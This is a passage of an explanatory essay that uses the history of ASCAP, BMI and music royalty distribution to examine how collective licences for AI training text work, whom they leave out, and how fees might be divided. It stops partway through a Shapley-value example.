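These were established composers, however. The boogie-woogie pianist Meade Lux Lewis had two hits that sold more than 500,000 records, but ASCAP turned him down, then relented after the magazine DownBeat publicised the case in 1942. According to a history of boogie-woogie quoted in Antique Phonograph News' *Music, Money and Songwriters*, ASCAP never explained the refusal. The historian could only guess whether the reason was racial discrimination or a low opinion of the music. The music scholar Reebee Garofalo, quoted by Priceonomics, calls the ASCAP of this period a "closed society".

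Some white writers outside the mainstream also joined late. Bentley Ackley, who worked for the evangelist Billy Sunday, published his first song in 1892 and wrote some 3,000 gospel songs, but didn't join until 1937. His brother Alfred, another prolific hymn writer, joined in 1941. The dates come from McNamara's directory, which doesn't record when people applied, so the brothers may not have applied earlier.

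ASCAP had no general colour bar, but its admission rules and its directors' judgement probably kept out many people who wrote blues and country music. Without a list of failed applicants, it is hard to tell how much of this was due to racial prejudice, snobbery about certain kinds of music, or the rule about published songs.

### The fight over radio

Radio gave ASCAP a large new income. Its fee rose from 3% to 5% of station revenue during the 1930s, and its receipts from radio rose from $750,000 in 1932 to $4.3 million in 1939, according to History of Rock's *American Society Composers and Publishers (ASCAP)*. The stations' contracts ran until the end of 1940. In the summer of 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) asked what ASCAP would want after that, and ASCAP promised a meeting on 2 August. When the broadcasters' delegation arrived, ASCAP's president, Gene Buck, was on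 holiday in California. In September a special convention of broadcasters voted to set up their own music supplier, which became Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI).

ASCAP announced its terms in March 1940. Radio World's *This Boycott Changed American Music* and a University of Oregon textbook chapter, *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes*, say that ASCAP tripled its fees, but accounts from closer to the time give a smaller increase. Broadcasting (1950) put the rise at between 70% and 100%, including a new 7.5% charge on the networks. The NAB's figure of $9 million a year was also about double what radio had been paying.

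BMI had less than a year to build a repertoire. It raised money from stations across the country, but nearly all established songwriters belonged to ASCAP, so BMI bought music wherever it could. One early contract covered about 2,500 songs from the M. M. Cole company, mostly folk, cowboy and "hillbilly" songs, as the trade then called country music. The publisher Ralph Peer, who had recorded blues and country musicians in the 1920s, was also among BMI's first suppliers, according to BMI Magazine (1969). By June 1940 BMI was producing about seven new songs and about 25 arrangements of out-of-copyright tunes a week.

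TIME expected it to control only 10,000 works by the new year, less than 1% of ASCAP's 1,270,000. The NAB advertised more than 140,000 pieces available to subscribers, but didn't specify in its pamphlet how many were under copyright or worth playing.

At midnight on 31 December 1940 the old licences expired, and the networks and most stations stopped broadcasting ASCAP songs. Jack Benny could no longer play his theme tune, "Love in Bloom", on the air. Stations relied heavily on music that nobody owned, above all Stephen Foster's "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair", which TIME's *33 Plaintiffs* later described as a new hit at the age of 87. Glenn Miller recorded swing arrangements of "American Patrol" and "Song of the Volga Boatmen". Latin American songs such as "Perfidia" were played often, and country music and blues got more airtime than before.

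ASCAP's music did not disappear completely. TIME's *No Letup* reports that the society planned a weekly programme of its songs on about 110 independent stations and put Cole Porter on three New York stations to see whether his music would draw listeners from the networks. The Mutual network settled in May 1941. NBC and CBS held out until the end of October, by which time ASCAP had accepted 2.75% of network revenue and 2.25% of local station revenue. That was about half the old rate for stations, although the networks now paid their own charge. Antique Phonograph News says audiences did not fall during the boycott, but it gives no ratings.

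The boycott clearly changed what radio stations played for ten months, but its first effect was to bring back a lot of very old music. Most of the living writers who gained in the longer run did so because BMI kept operating after the dispute ended.

### What the consent decrees changed

The Justice Department had meanwhile brought antitrust cases against both societies. Each settled in early 1941 by accepting a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides agree to. ASCAP had to offer stations a licence for individual programmes, treat similar customers alike, and allow members to license their own songs directly. It also had to consider writers for membership after one published song instead of five.

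A 1950 amendment reduced ASCAP's power further. Anyone who applied for a licence could begin using the repertoire at once, and if the two sides couldn't agree on a fee, a federal judge would set it. ASCAP could no longer threaten to take its songs off the air while it argued for more money.

The easier admission rule and competition from BMI seem to have increased ASCAP's membership quickly. By 1948 it had 1,890 writers, about 70% more than in 1939, although the later figure includes dead members whose heirs still collected royalties. Of the first 21 writers in McNamara's alphabetical directory, ten joined in 1941 or later. Some songwriters may therefore have been admitted to ASCAP because of competition from BMI.

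### Did BMI make room for country, R&B and rock?

BMI has claimed a larger role than this. BMI's *The Explosion of American Music 1940-1990* (1990) credits BMI with opening network radio to country and rhythm and blues, which the music business had largely kept off it. Marc Hugunin's 1979 article "ASCAP, BMI and the Democratization of American Popular Music" and John Ryan's 1985 book on the controversy made a more scholarly case for BMI's importance. The basic argument is that broadcasters needed songs from outside ASCAP, so BMI signed writers whom ASCAP had neglected. Those writers and their publishers could then earn money from airplay, so they had reason to produce and promote more music.

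There is good evidence that many more people were paid. Broadcasting Telecasting reported in 1957 that more than 5,400 writers were being paid for performances, up from about 1,100 before BMI. Active publishers had increased from perhaps 150 to more than 1,200. Fats Domino, Chuck Berry and Little Richard all belonged to BMI, according to its history of rhythm and blues.

But most of BMI's publishers had little success on network radio. Of the roughly 2,590 under contract in 1956, 2,230 (86%) did not have a single song played there in the second quarter of the year. Some may have done well on local stations, which the count leaves out, but belonging to a repertoire did not guarantee much of an audience.

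The timing also counts against the strongest version of the claim, since BMI started in 1940 and rock and roll broke through in the mid-1950s. "Why 1955?" (1990), by the sociologist Richard Peterson, treats BMI as only one of several causes. Television had taken much of network radio's audience. After the war, the government had licensed many new local stations, which needed cheap programmes and so hired disc jockeys to play records. The new 45 rpm single was light and hard to break, which helped small independent labels distribute their music. Portable transistor radios let teenagers listen away from their parents. Peterson argued that suitable performers and a potential audience had existed earlier, but that the industry had not been organised to bring them together.

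Peterson's explanation fits the timing better. It also fits the history of recording, since companies were selling blues and country records in the 1920s, long before BMI. Britain had a single performing rights society and no counterpart to BMI, yet rock and roll became popular there too. That comparison has limited value, because British listeners could hear records made under the American system.

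Writers outside ASCAP also faced difficulties after the boycott. In August 1942, just as BMI's writers were becoming better known, the musicians' union began a strike that stopped most new recording. Record companies reissued old discs instead, many of which contained ASCAP songs. The University of Oregon textbook still partly credits the 1941 boycott for the success of rhythm and blues and country in the early 1940s. That could be right even though the strike delayed new recordings, because it did not undo the publicity that some of this music had already received.

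### How much airtime did BMI have?

Some accounts greatly exaggerate BMI's success on radio. Antique Phonograph News and History of Rock's *Celler Hearings* both say that it licensed 80% of the music on radio by the mid-1950s. But figures that ASCAP gave to a congressional committee show that its songs accounted for 84.05% of radio performances of copyrighted works in 1955, leaving 15.95% for everyone else, including BMI. Broadcasting Telecasting warned that these figures drew mainly on network programmes, so they probably understated BMI's share of all radio.

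In early 1960 BMI's chairman, Sydney Kaye, said that BMI supplied a third of the music local stations played and ASCAP practically all the rest (Broadcasting Telecasting, 1960). The societies' licence income suggests a similar split, though their accounting years differed.

| Measure | ASCAP | BMI or others | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio performances, 1955 | 84% | 16% | ASCAP |
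| Television performances, 1955 | 90% | 10% | ASCAP |
| Local radio plays, around 1960 | nearly two-thirds | one-third | BMI |
| The two societies' licence income, 1956 | 73% | 27% | annual reports |

None of these figures is neutral. Kaye was answering complaints that broadcasters favoured BMI, so a low share helped his case. But the complaints came from ASCAP's members, and ASCAP's own figure of 84% did little to support them. BMI very probably had far less than 80% of radio performances at the time. Somebody may have switched the two societies' shares, or confused all radio music with current hits, where Kaye acknowledged that BMI did better.

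The complaints of favouritism were serious because broadcasters owned BMI. Thirty-three songwriters sued BMI, the networks and their record companies in 1953, alleging a conspiracy against other music. Oscar Hammerstein had contributed money to the suit, but said under oath that he did not know of a network or station that had discriminated against ASCAP music. Almost every station had blanket licences from both societies by then, so playing BMI songs saved it no money that year. But broadcasters had a longer-term interest in BMI's success, since a strong alternative to ASCAP would help them bargain over the next ASCAP contract.

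A third of local airplay would still be a large gain for a society that had not existed in 1938. But that share doesn't measure how much rhythm and blues or country people heard, because BMI also licensed ordinary pop songs and ASCAP licensed some blues. BMI probably helped both genres by paying their writers and giving stations an easy way to license their songs. The spread of local stations and cheap records seems to better explain how the music reached a mass audience.

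### Why is a blanket licence legal?

Rights remained concentrated after BMI began competing with ASCAP. Cirace observed in *CBS v. ASCAP* that the two societies together came to control performance rights in virtually every American song under copyright. In a 2019 review of the consent decrees, iHeartMedia, a radio company that pays both societies and wanted the decrees kept, put their combined share at more than 90% of American compositions.

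CBS challenged the system in court in 1969. The network wanted to pay according to the songs it used. It argued that the blanket licence was illegal price fixing because thousands of songwriters who should have been competing were, in effect, selling at one price. American courts treat ordinary price fixing as illegal per se, so they do not consider whether it had benefits. A federal appeals court agreed that this rule applied to the blanket licence.

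The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1979. In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS*, Justice White held that the societies offered immediate use of a huge repertoire without the risk of an infringement suit, which no single songwriter could supply. Selling songs one at a time would have required many negotiations, and each owner would have had to watch for unauthorised use. Songwriters could also still sell rights directly to CBS. Courts therefore had to weigh the blanket licence's benefits against the harm to competition. The appeals court did so in 1980 and ruled for the societies, because CBS had not shown that buying directly was impractical.

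Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, partly because of the blanket licence's effect on lesser-known songwriters. A network with a blanket licence pays the same whether it uses a famous song or an unknown one, so an unknown writer cannot win business by charging less, and a programme director has no financial reason to choose an obscure song over a hit. This is a disadvantage of treating all songwriters in a repertoire equally.

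White's reasoning would help a society that licensed text to AI companies, because a developer may want millions of works and could not approach each owner separately. But the societies in *BMI v. CBS* operated under court supervision, and their members remained free to license their work directly. A text society that forbade its members to do so would have a weaker defence.

### What could happen with text?

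Admission rules could matter as much for writers as they did for songwriters. A rule that admits only books from recognised publishers or articles from registered periodicals might look neutral while leaving out forum posts, community newsletters and much of the writing in small languages. If AI companies spent their whole licensing budget on a society's repertoire, the excluded writers would be in the position of a songwriter outside ASCAP in the 1930s. The comparison is weaker where the law lets developers train on the open web without paying, because outsiders' text then costs them no more than members' text.

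A large text society could also refuse to license its repertoire, or ask for more than developers would pay. Unlike a radio station, which needed ASCAP's permission each day it played the society's songs, an AI company that lost a licence would keep the benefit of past training and miss the text mainly in future models and live retrieval. Lawmakers who wanted to prevent refusals could copy ASCAP's 1950 settlement, which guaranteed access and left disputed prices to a judge. Writers who object to any use of their work for training would probably oppose that.

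AI companies might respond to a rights society's high fees by financing a competing society, as broadcasters did with BMI. That could help neglected writers, but only if the companies needed their text. BMI signed country and blues writers because stations had hours of airtime to fill. A developer that lost access to recent newspapers might use public-domain books or generate synthetic text instead.

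The use of a licensed text would be much harder to track than the use of a song. A music rights society can count each broadcast of a song and use the counts to divide its fees. A language model draws on patterns from a vast number of texts whenever it answers a question. The developer can record how often it trained on an article, but no one can tell from that record how much the article affected a particular answer. Retrieval is more like radio, because the system fetches identifiable pages.

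Listeners also knew which song they were hearing. Someone who liked a Fats Domino record could request it again, buy it and look for others like it, so a few plays could lead to many more. A chatbot user may get an answer that depends partly on a small newspaper's archive without seeing the newspaper's name. Even if a licence brought the archive into the training corpus, the newspaper would have little chance of gaining readers from such answers.

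## How do collective licences for AI training work, and whom do they cover?

Writers and publishers of text have had licensing societies like ASCAP since the 1970s, when schools wanted to photocopy chapters and articles without buying whole books. Sweden's society signed the first photocopying agreement with the government in 1973, and similar societies now license copying by universities, companies and public offices in much of the world. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris (2025) report in *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI* that some of these societies have begun to sell AI licences too. Both work for IFRRO, the societies' international federation, and expect this business to grow. Most of the licences they describe let office workers use text with AI tools but do not let developers train public models on it.

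### From mandate to payment

A voluntary collective licence starts with a mandate from rightsholders. According to the Copyright Clearance Center's *AI Systems Training License* (2026), the American scheme takes non-exclusive mandates, so a publisher can join it and still license the same books directly to OpenAI. In Britain, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) gathers mandates from writers, and Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) gathers them from publishers. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells licences on behalf of both.

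A mandate to license photocopying doesn't necessarily cover AI training. Someone also has to work out whether the author or the publisher controls the right to license training, and older publishing contracts rarely mention that right.

The society's repertoire consists of the works covered by its mandates, plus foreign works it can license through agreements with societies abroad. The society then sets a tariff. Photocopying licences often charge by the number of students or employees, which makes little sense for training, since a company with 50 staff can build a model that millions of people use. The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) sometimes lets rightsholders set the price for each work. In Britain, the Copyright Tribunal can rule on disputed licence terms, much as a US federal judge can set ASCAP's fees.

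The developer also needs the text itself. CCC's licence gives permission to use material that the customer already buys or subscribes to, but the customer has to get the files elsewhere. Suppose the repertoire holds 10 million articles and a developer subscribes to journals containing 2 million, of which 1.5 million are in the repertoire. The licence then adds at most 1.5 million articles to the corpus. A small journal whose publisher has joined CCC gains nothing from a developer that doesn't subscribe to it. By contrast, a radio station with a blanket licence could play any ASCAP song it could get on a record or in sheet music.

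Finally, the developer reports what it used, and the society pays its members by a formula. The formula is hard to design for AI, and reporting is difficult too. Gervais and Finlay (2026), who favour these licences, say in *Collective Management* that societies may have to adapt their databases to track how language models use each work.

CCC announced its training licence in March 2025 and in 2026 was inviting rightsholders to join. Its intended customers include companies building help portals for their own products, software firms selling AI tools, and businesses that fine-tune someone else's model, training it further for a particular job. Most of these companies adapt existing models. A developer pretraining a general model could presumably apply, but CCC names no licensees of any kind.

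The British bodies announced their Generative AI Training Licence in April 2025, and Gervais and Finlay describe it as recently launched. It covers published text for training, fine-tuning and retrieval, and is mainly meant to help rightsholders who can't negotiate for themselves. No leading AI developer appears to have announced buying either licence.

British writers seem willing to take part. ALCS surveyed more than 13,500 of its members in 2024, and 81% said they would support a collective licence if the society could secure one. 91% thought that developers should ask permission before training on their work. But supporting a licence in a survey is easier than judging a real one with a price attached, and members who answer surveys about AI may care more about it than those who don't.

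### Prompts, retrieval or training?

Customers can tell little about what a licence permits from the word "AI" in its name. In July 2024 CCC added AI rights to its annual business licence, but only for use inside the customer's organisation. VG Wort, the German society for text, followed with a licence that lets companies and public authorities train systems internally, as long as they don't sell or distribute the resulting summaries. The Japanese society JAC added similar internal rights in 2025. Australia's Copyright Agency lets staff paste articles into an AI tool as part of a prompt, but expressly excludes training. CLA gave British workplaces permission to use works in prompts in early 2025, while it was still consulting on training.

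These licences are useful to a drug company that wants to summarise thousands of journal articles, but they don't change the training data of any public chatbot. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, governments told the EU's Council in 2025 that collecting societies in the EU still rarely licensed works for AI training.

Several newer schemes cover websites and news, where the older societies are weaker. Real Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025, is a standard format for websites to state their terms for AI companies, including a price. An associated non-profit, the RSL Collective, negotiates with AI companies and collects royalties, which gives both sides a single point of contact, as Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* explains. Websites can join for free. The terms can cover training as well as retrieval, so RSL is potentially the broadest of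 these schemes. But the terms have no effect on a company that ignores them, and according to *AI Trains on Your Art*, an online essay from early 2026, no major AI company had agreed to honour the standard.

SPUR, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, sells no licence, though it is sometimes grouped with these schemes. The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News founded it in February 2026 to agree common standards for AI deals. More than 40 new members, including the New York Times and The Economist, had joined by October (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Tobitt's publication, Press Gazette, is an associate member. SPUR may help its members get better contracts, but each still signs its own, and several already have deals with OpenAI. Publishers outside the coalition benefit only if its standards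 spread.

Microsoft took a different approach with its Publisher Content Marketplace, which it introduced in February 2026. Publishers set their terms, and AI companies pay according to how much their products use the text to answer questions. The first publishers were mostly large American groups such as Condé Nast and Hearst, though Microsoft says smaller ones can take part. Microsoft runs the market and also buys text there for its Copilot assistant. Broadcasters had a similar double role when they owned BMI.

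Yahoo became the first licensee of another collective scheme, ILC, in November 2026. Payments depend on how much of a publisher's content an AI product uses and whether it credits the source, so a publisher may earn less when the product checks a fact than when it displays detailed election results, according to Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*. All the uses Deck lists occur while the product produces an answer. Yahoo is a large internet company but not a leading model developer.

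| Scheme | Covers training? | Covers retrieval? | Leading AI developer taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCC's AI Systems Training License | yes | not its main purpose | none named |
| CLA, ALCS and PLS licence | yes | yes | none announced |
| RSL Collective | yes, if the site's terms do | yes, if the site's terms do | none as of early 2026 |
| SPUR | sells no licence | sells no licence | not applicable |
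| Microsoft's marketplace | no | yes | Microsoft |
| ILC | no sign of it | yes | none known; Yahoo is the first licensee |

Only the schemes for retrieval have known buyers, which fits the trend in bilateral deals. A developer that thinks it can legally train without a licence has little reason to buy one from a collecting society, and in the United States signing one could weaken its fair use defence.

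### Who is missing?

Some writers who could join a collective licence don't. Small and independent creators often lack the time or knowledge to sign up, according to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, although they may have the most to lose from AI. A large publisher's staff may fill in the forms for a novelist, but a self-published historian has to find the scheme alone. Online marketplaces have the same problem. Created by Humans, a start-up that partnered with the Authors Guild in 2024, offers to license individual writers' books, but the writers must know about it and agree.

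Coverage also varies by country. IFRRO has more than 160 members in around 90 countries, so more than half the world's countries have none. A few of those may have a society outside the federation, but far more countries have a society that sells no AI licence. By mid-2025, Huss-Ekerhult and Baris had identified such licences in only five countries, all of them rich: the United States, Britain, Germany, Australia and Japan.

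Agreements between societies can partly fill this gap. If a Kenyan society represents a Swahili publisher and has an agreement with CLA that covers AI, CLA could license the publisher's books in London. But the agreement covers only rights that the Kenyan society has a mandate to license. Some countries also have separate societies for different languages. Canada has Access Copyright for English and Copibec for French, so French-language writers in Québec have their own organisation. Most smaller languages have no society of their own, so their speakers depend on a national one whose members may write mainly in another language.

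Forum posts are missing for a different reason. The photocopying societies license formally published works, and their members are authors and publishers. Someone who has spent ten years answering questions about tractor repair on a forum may own the copyright in thousands of useful posts, but probably doesn't think of them as a body of work to license. RSL can cover such writing, since Reddit and Medium backed it at its launch. The site's operator would then decide the terms and keep the money, unless it chose to share it with its users.

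Because of this omission, a developer that trained only on the older societies' repertoires would have plenty of journals and books but far less informal writing, even if every eligible author had joined. Forum posts include dialects, slang, practical knowledge and opinions that few editors would commission. ASCAP's admission rules had a similar effect, because a writer needed published songs to join.

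The last group missing from collective licences is large owners, who stay out by choice. Stratton (2025) writes in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* that most publishing houses prefer direct licensing in most circumstances. Stratton was previously deputy general counsel of the Association of American Publishers, the trade body for leading US publishers, so this account of what they want is well informed. Gervais and Finlay also think direct deals make sense for an owner with a large, well-known catalogue.

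### What happens when the large owners leave

A large publisher can usually earn more by licensing alone, but its departure reduces the remaining members' income even if buyers value their work as much as before. For example, a society might charge $50 million a year for its full repertoire, of which the smaller members' works account for $15 million, and have fixed running costs of $5 million. If all members share the costs in proportion, the smaller members receive $13.5 million. If the large owners leave, the society collects $15 million, still spends $5 million on running costs, and has $10 million left for the smaller members, about a quarter less than before.

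The loss of bargaining power may be worse. A developer that has already signed with the ten biggest publishers has less need of a blanket licence. It can refuse the society's price and either do without the remaining works or train on them unlicensed and risk a lawsuit from a small owner. Wolters Kluwer's analysis also concludes that voluntary societies lack bargaining power against companies that can deal directly with large suppliers.

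From 2011, several of the biggest music publishers withdrew their digital rights from the licensing society ASCAP, but left radio and other rights with it, so that they could negotiate directly with streaming services such as Pandora. A federal judge ruled in 2013 that ASCAP's consent decree didn't allow it to withhold the works from Pandora while continuing to license them to others, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. Publishers therefore had to license all their rights through ASCAP or leave it entirely and collect from every bar and radio station themselves. Text societies have no comparable rule, and CCC's non-exclusive terms let a publisher license its most valuable books directly and leave the others in the collective licence.

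Those terms do help small owners, because a large publisher that could not make its own deals might refuse to join at all, and a pool with part of its catalogue is better than one with none. But the society then depends on large owners to offer something through the pool that developers still want to buy.

### Is collective licensing feasible at this scale?

Sceptics doubt that any society could license enough text for a general model. *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (Sag, 2025) also questions whether CCC has the authority to sell AI licences, because it is unclear whether the relevant owners have given it a mandate. Sag offers no evidence from CCC's contracts, and the society's open invitation to rightsholders suggests that it is collecting AI mandates. Still, the doubt is reasonable, and even Gervais and Finlay, who disagree with Sag about almost everything else,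 accept that societies will probably need clearer mandates for AI.

Sag's broader objection is harder to answer. Nobody actively manages most of the works on the internet, let alone offers them for licensing, and new mandates from professional authors won't change that. If every use in training needed a licence, developers couldn't train on most of what people have written. Anthropic made nearly the same point to the US Copyright Office in 2023. It has an interest in the conclusion because it trains on such text, but it is right that most works on the internet are unmanaged.

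Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, discussed the prospects for collective licensing as a possible compromise in a November 2025 keynote (Samuelson 2025, *Generative AI*). Her earlier article in the UCLA Law Review set out practical objections, which Stephens summarises with some impatience in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*. She argues that the licence would have to be extremely broad because generative AI uses every kind of content, and that somebody would have to decide whether a developer pays once for a work or each time it trains on it. She also expects such a system to be very difficult and expensive to run.

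The second objection is the easiest to deal with, because a contract can specify whether a fee covers one model, a period of years or every later model, though the parties may disagree about the price. Breadth is a more serious problem. A text society can't license photographs, recordings or text whose owners haven't joined. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, raises the same concern. A developer would therefore need several licences and would still have gaps. The cost of administration depends on how many people a society has to identify and pay, so including forum users would raise it a lot.

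Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Finlay, a Canadian copyright lawyer, answer these doubts in a paper that CCC hosts on its website. They argue that when a deal would cost more than the permission is worth, the user either gives up or uses the work without paying, and that a collecting society can prevent this by spreading the cost.

They also argue that licences give developers certainty that the courts won't provide soon. More than 50 lawsuits over AI training and outputs were pending in the United States in October 2025, and a judgment in one country doesn't settle the law in another. A licence valid in several countries would let a developer avoid much of this uncertainty, but only for the works in the repertoire. If a corpus contains 10 million licensed articles and 500 million unlicensed pages, the developer still has to rely on a copyright exception for the pages.

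Stratton avoids this difficulty by limiting the claim to professional writing. The AAP has about 110 members, and a licence from one publisher can cover more than 100,000 titles. Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers trained on, held around 190,000. Two or three contracts could therefore have supplied a legal collection of similar size, though not the same books. Stratton also cites nearly 4,000 agreements between News Corp's subsidiary Dow Jones and news publishers, which show that one company can sign up thousands of owners. But Dow Jones already had relationships with many of them through Factiva, its news database, and it first used the rights to summarise articles for Factiva's customers.

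For news on the web, Stratton uses a count that the American publisher Ziff Davis released in 2024. Fifteen large publishing groups, including Ziff Davis, accounted for 9.9% of the web addresses in OpenWebText, an open imitation of the web collection on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, and 12.0% of those in its successor. Stratton takes this as evidence that a few contracts can cover a lot of news, but contracts with these groups would still leave out roughly nine in ten of the addresses. Both collections favoured pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, so the groups' share of a less selective crawl would probably be smaller.

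Part of Stratton's case comes from developers' own statements. Meta told the Copyright Office that training data is "highly substitutable", meaning that a large and varied corpus works equally well without any particular text. Stratton concludes that a developer could do without any publisher that refused to sell. This helps to show that licensing is practical. But if any one owner's text is replaceable, a small owner can hardly demand a good price for it, and a developer might never notice that a minority's writing was missing.

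Sag and Stratton therefore disagree less than they seem to. Developers could license most professionally published text in the main languages if they had to, and the growth of direct deals supports Stratton on that point. But Sag is right that they could not license the whole web by collecting voluntary mandates. Stratton expressly leaves non-professional writing for others to study, and neither offers much to writers outside both the large publishers and the societies.

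Wolters Kluwer's analysis suggests that better technology might reach more of these writers than new collective schemes would. Online advertising systems already process billions of tiny transactions a day, and a licensing system could automatically read a work's terms, record its use and arrange a small payment. This could make joining cheaper, but the system would still need buyers, which RSL has found hard to attract. In March 2026, the European Parliament called for voluntary collective agreements in each sector, with help from the EU's intellectual property office.

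### Can a society charge for a use that is already legal?

European societies have an additional problem, because the EU's text and data mining exception may already allow much of what they want to license. The Swedish society Stim launched what it described as the world's first collective AI licence for music in September 2025, and the Nordic music societies say in Stim's *Position on licensing of generative AI* that developing any AI model involves acts that require a licence. But Advocate General Szpunar considers that the exception normally covers training unless the owner has opted out.

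In *Licensing works for AI* (2026), Viveca Still, a legal adviser at Finland's finance ministry, examines whether the Nordic societies' licences comply with EU law. According to Still, the exact reach of the mining exception is uncertain, but it is clearer that an AI company needs permission to include protected material in its output and doesn't need permission for a use that an exception plainly covers. The study's main question is whether a society may nevertheless sell a licence that extends to uses that need no permission.

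The answer depends on the EU's 2014 directive on collecting societies, which requires them to negotiate in good faith and set tariffs that are reasonable in relation to the economic value of the rights in use. A fee for something the customer may do for free is hard to justify under that standard. A bundled licence is less clear-cut, because the customer may be paying mainly for outputs or retrieval, with training included to avoid arguments about where the exception ends. The society would then need to show that the price reflects the parts that require permission.

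The distinction between retrieval and training also affects which mandates a news society needs. In EU law, press publishers have their own right over online uses of their publications, separate from the copyright in each article. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats retrieval by a chatbot as such a use, but not training. If the court agrees, a society that holds only the publishers' right could license retrieval but not training. To license training, it would need the copyright in the articles, which may belong partly to freelance journalists.

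Denmark's culture ministry approved the country's first extended collective licence for text mining and AI tools in December 2025 (Foged, 2026, *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*). One safer course for a society is to charge for training only where the owner has opted out of the text-mining exception. A member who never opted out would then have no training right to sell. Some societies opt out on their members' behalf, as the French music society Sacem did in 2023, but that doesn't help non-members.

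## How is licence money divided, and who gets little or nothing?

A society that sells an AI licence must split the fee among its members. The formula for this split, called the distribution rule, can matter more to a small publisher than the size of the fee. Music societies have divided money among works of very unequal popularity for over a century, and they pay little or nothing for rarely played songs.

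### What happens to rarely played songs?

Music societies generally pay in proportion to plays. They can count every play or, where that would cost too much, estimate from a sample. Suppose a society samples 1% of plays at random and counts each one as 100. A song with 10,000 plays will appear in the sample about 100 times, so its writer gets roughly the right amount. A song with 10 plays has a 90% chance of not appearing at all, and if it does appear, its writer gets at least ten times too much. Across thousands of such songs, the total paid is about right, but most of the writers get nothing.

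Streaming services can count every play, which removes this element of luck, but a song may still earn less than the payment costs to process. According to Sag, ASCAP sends a cheque only to members who have earned at least $100, and the minimum for direct deposit is $1.

Royalties also go unpaid when nobody knows whom to pay. The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) collects royalties that streaming services in the United States owe to songwriters and music publishers under a statutory licence. For each recording, it has to work out which song was played and who owns that song. According to its *2025 Annual Royalty Recap*, the MLC still held $614.9 million in February 2026. Of this, $328.2 million, or 7.8% of all the money it had processed since 2021, came from recordings it had not matched to any registered song. Another $260.5 million was for songs it had identified but whose owners had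 not claimed their full shares. The rest was on hold, mostly because of disputes and legal questions.

Far more musicians are missing out on pennies from unmatched recordings than on sums worth claiming. According to The MLC's *Looking One Year Ahead Market Share Distributions*, over 95% of unmatched recordings have earned less than $1 each, averaging 5 to 6 cents. Even 100 million such recordings would account for only about $5.5 million, so nearly all the unmatched money must come from the small remainder.

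The MLC can find some of these people if it looks for them. In 2025 it searched its unclaimed royalties for owners who had never registered, signed up more than 220 of them and paid them nearly $4 million, an average of about $18,000 each, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Some unmatched royalties also reach their owners with time. Streaming services had handed over about $397 million in royalties from before 2021 that they couldn't match themselves, and the MLC had paid out 59% of it by May 2026, according to its *May 2026 Historical Royalties Update* (2026).

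From early 2027, however, the MLC plans to distribute leftover royalties, as Congress requires, starting with those from January 2021. It will divide each streaming service's leftovers for a month among the owners of identified songs, in proportion to what their songs earned from that service that month. The money that unidentified songwriters earned will therefore go mainly to the owners of popular songs.

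The MLC points out that it will have held the 2021 money for about twice the legal minimum of three years. The US Copyright Office had recommended waiting at least five years. Billboard's *Copyright Office Recommends MLC's Distribution of Pre-2021 Unmatched Royalties Not Occur* reports that songwriters' groups welcomed that advice but complained that it ignored conflicts of interest on the MLC's board. A publisher with a large catalogue stands to gain from royalties the MLC fails to match.

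A collecting society for web text would probably match much less of it to authors. Most web pages have no machine-readable record of who wrote them (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025, *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*). Even a page that names its author seldom provides a way to pay them.

### Four ways to divide a fee for text

The simplest rule gives every work an equal share. Sag argues that a society covering everything in a training corpus could not improve on this rule, because nobody can tell which works shaped an answer. Anyone who had written a social media post would have a claim. If such a society had $1 billion to divide among 5 billion posts and pages, each would earn 20 cents, which might not cover a bank transfer. Sag concludes that no money would reach individual authors. That may be right for the whole web, but a society that covered only books could make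 equal payments large enough to be worth sending. It would still have to define a work, since a historian who published ten pamphlets would earn ten times as much as one who published the same text as one book.

A society could instead pay by the token, but this would favour large archives and reward padding. The society would also have to choose whether to count the tokens an owner delivers or those the developer uses. If it counted use, the developer's filters and sampling weights would determine the payments as well as the model's training. Writers in some small languages would happen to earn more per word, because the software that cuts text into tokens often splits words in those languages into more pieces than English words.

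Kandpal and Raffel estimate the cost of paying people to write a training corpus from scratch. They assume a typing speed of 30 words a minute, with no time for thought, and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. A 70,000-word novel would then cost about $150. These estimates are deliberately low, but at that rate the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 would cost roughly $25 billion. For each of the 64 models in their study, released between 2016 and 2024, writing the text would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model.

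Payment by citation is closest to counting plays. A publisher earns money when a chatbot shows its article as a source, and Microsoft's marketplace and ILC already pay for text according to how AI products use it. But citations mostly record which pages a chatbot fetches, so an archive that had helped a model learn a language would earn nothing unless the chatbot also fetched its pages. Most of the money would also go to the few outlets that chatbots cite most.

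The last option is to pay each source according to how much it improves the model. This seems the fairest in principle, but it requires a way to divide credit among sources that overlap.

### The Shapley value

The best-known method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Imagine that sources join the corpus one at a time, and record how much the model's value rises when each one joins. A source's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible orders of joining. For source *i* it is

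φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_π [v(S_π ∪ {i}) − v(S_π)]

where n is the number of sources, the sum runs over every order π, S_π is the set of sources that join before *i* in that order, and v(S) is the value of a model trained on the set S.

Suppose two newspapers, A and B, report the same national news, and an archive, C, holds text in a small language. A model trained on either newspaper or both is worth 6. C always adds 3, so a model trained on all three is worth 9.

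| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
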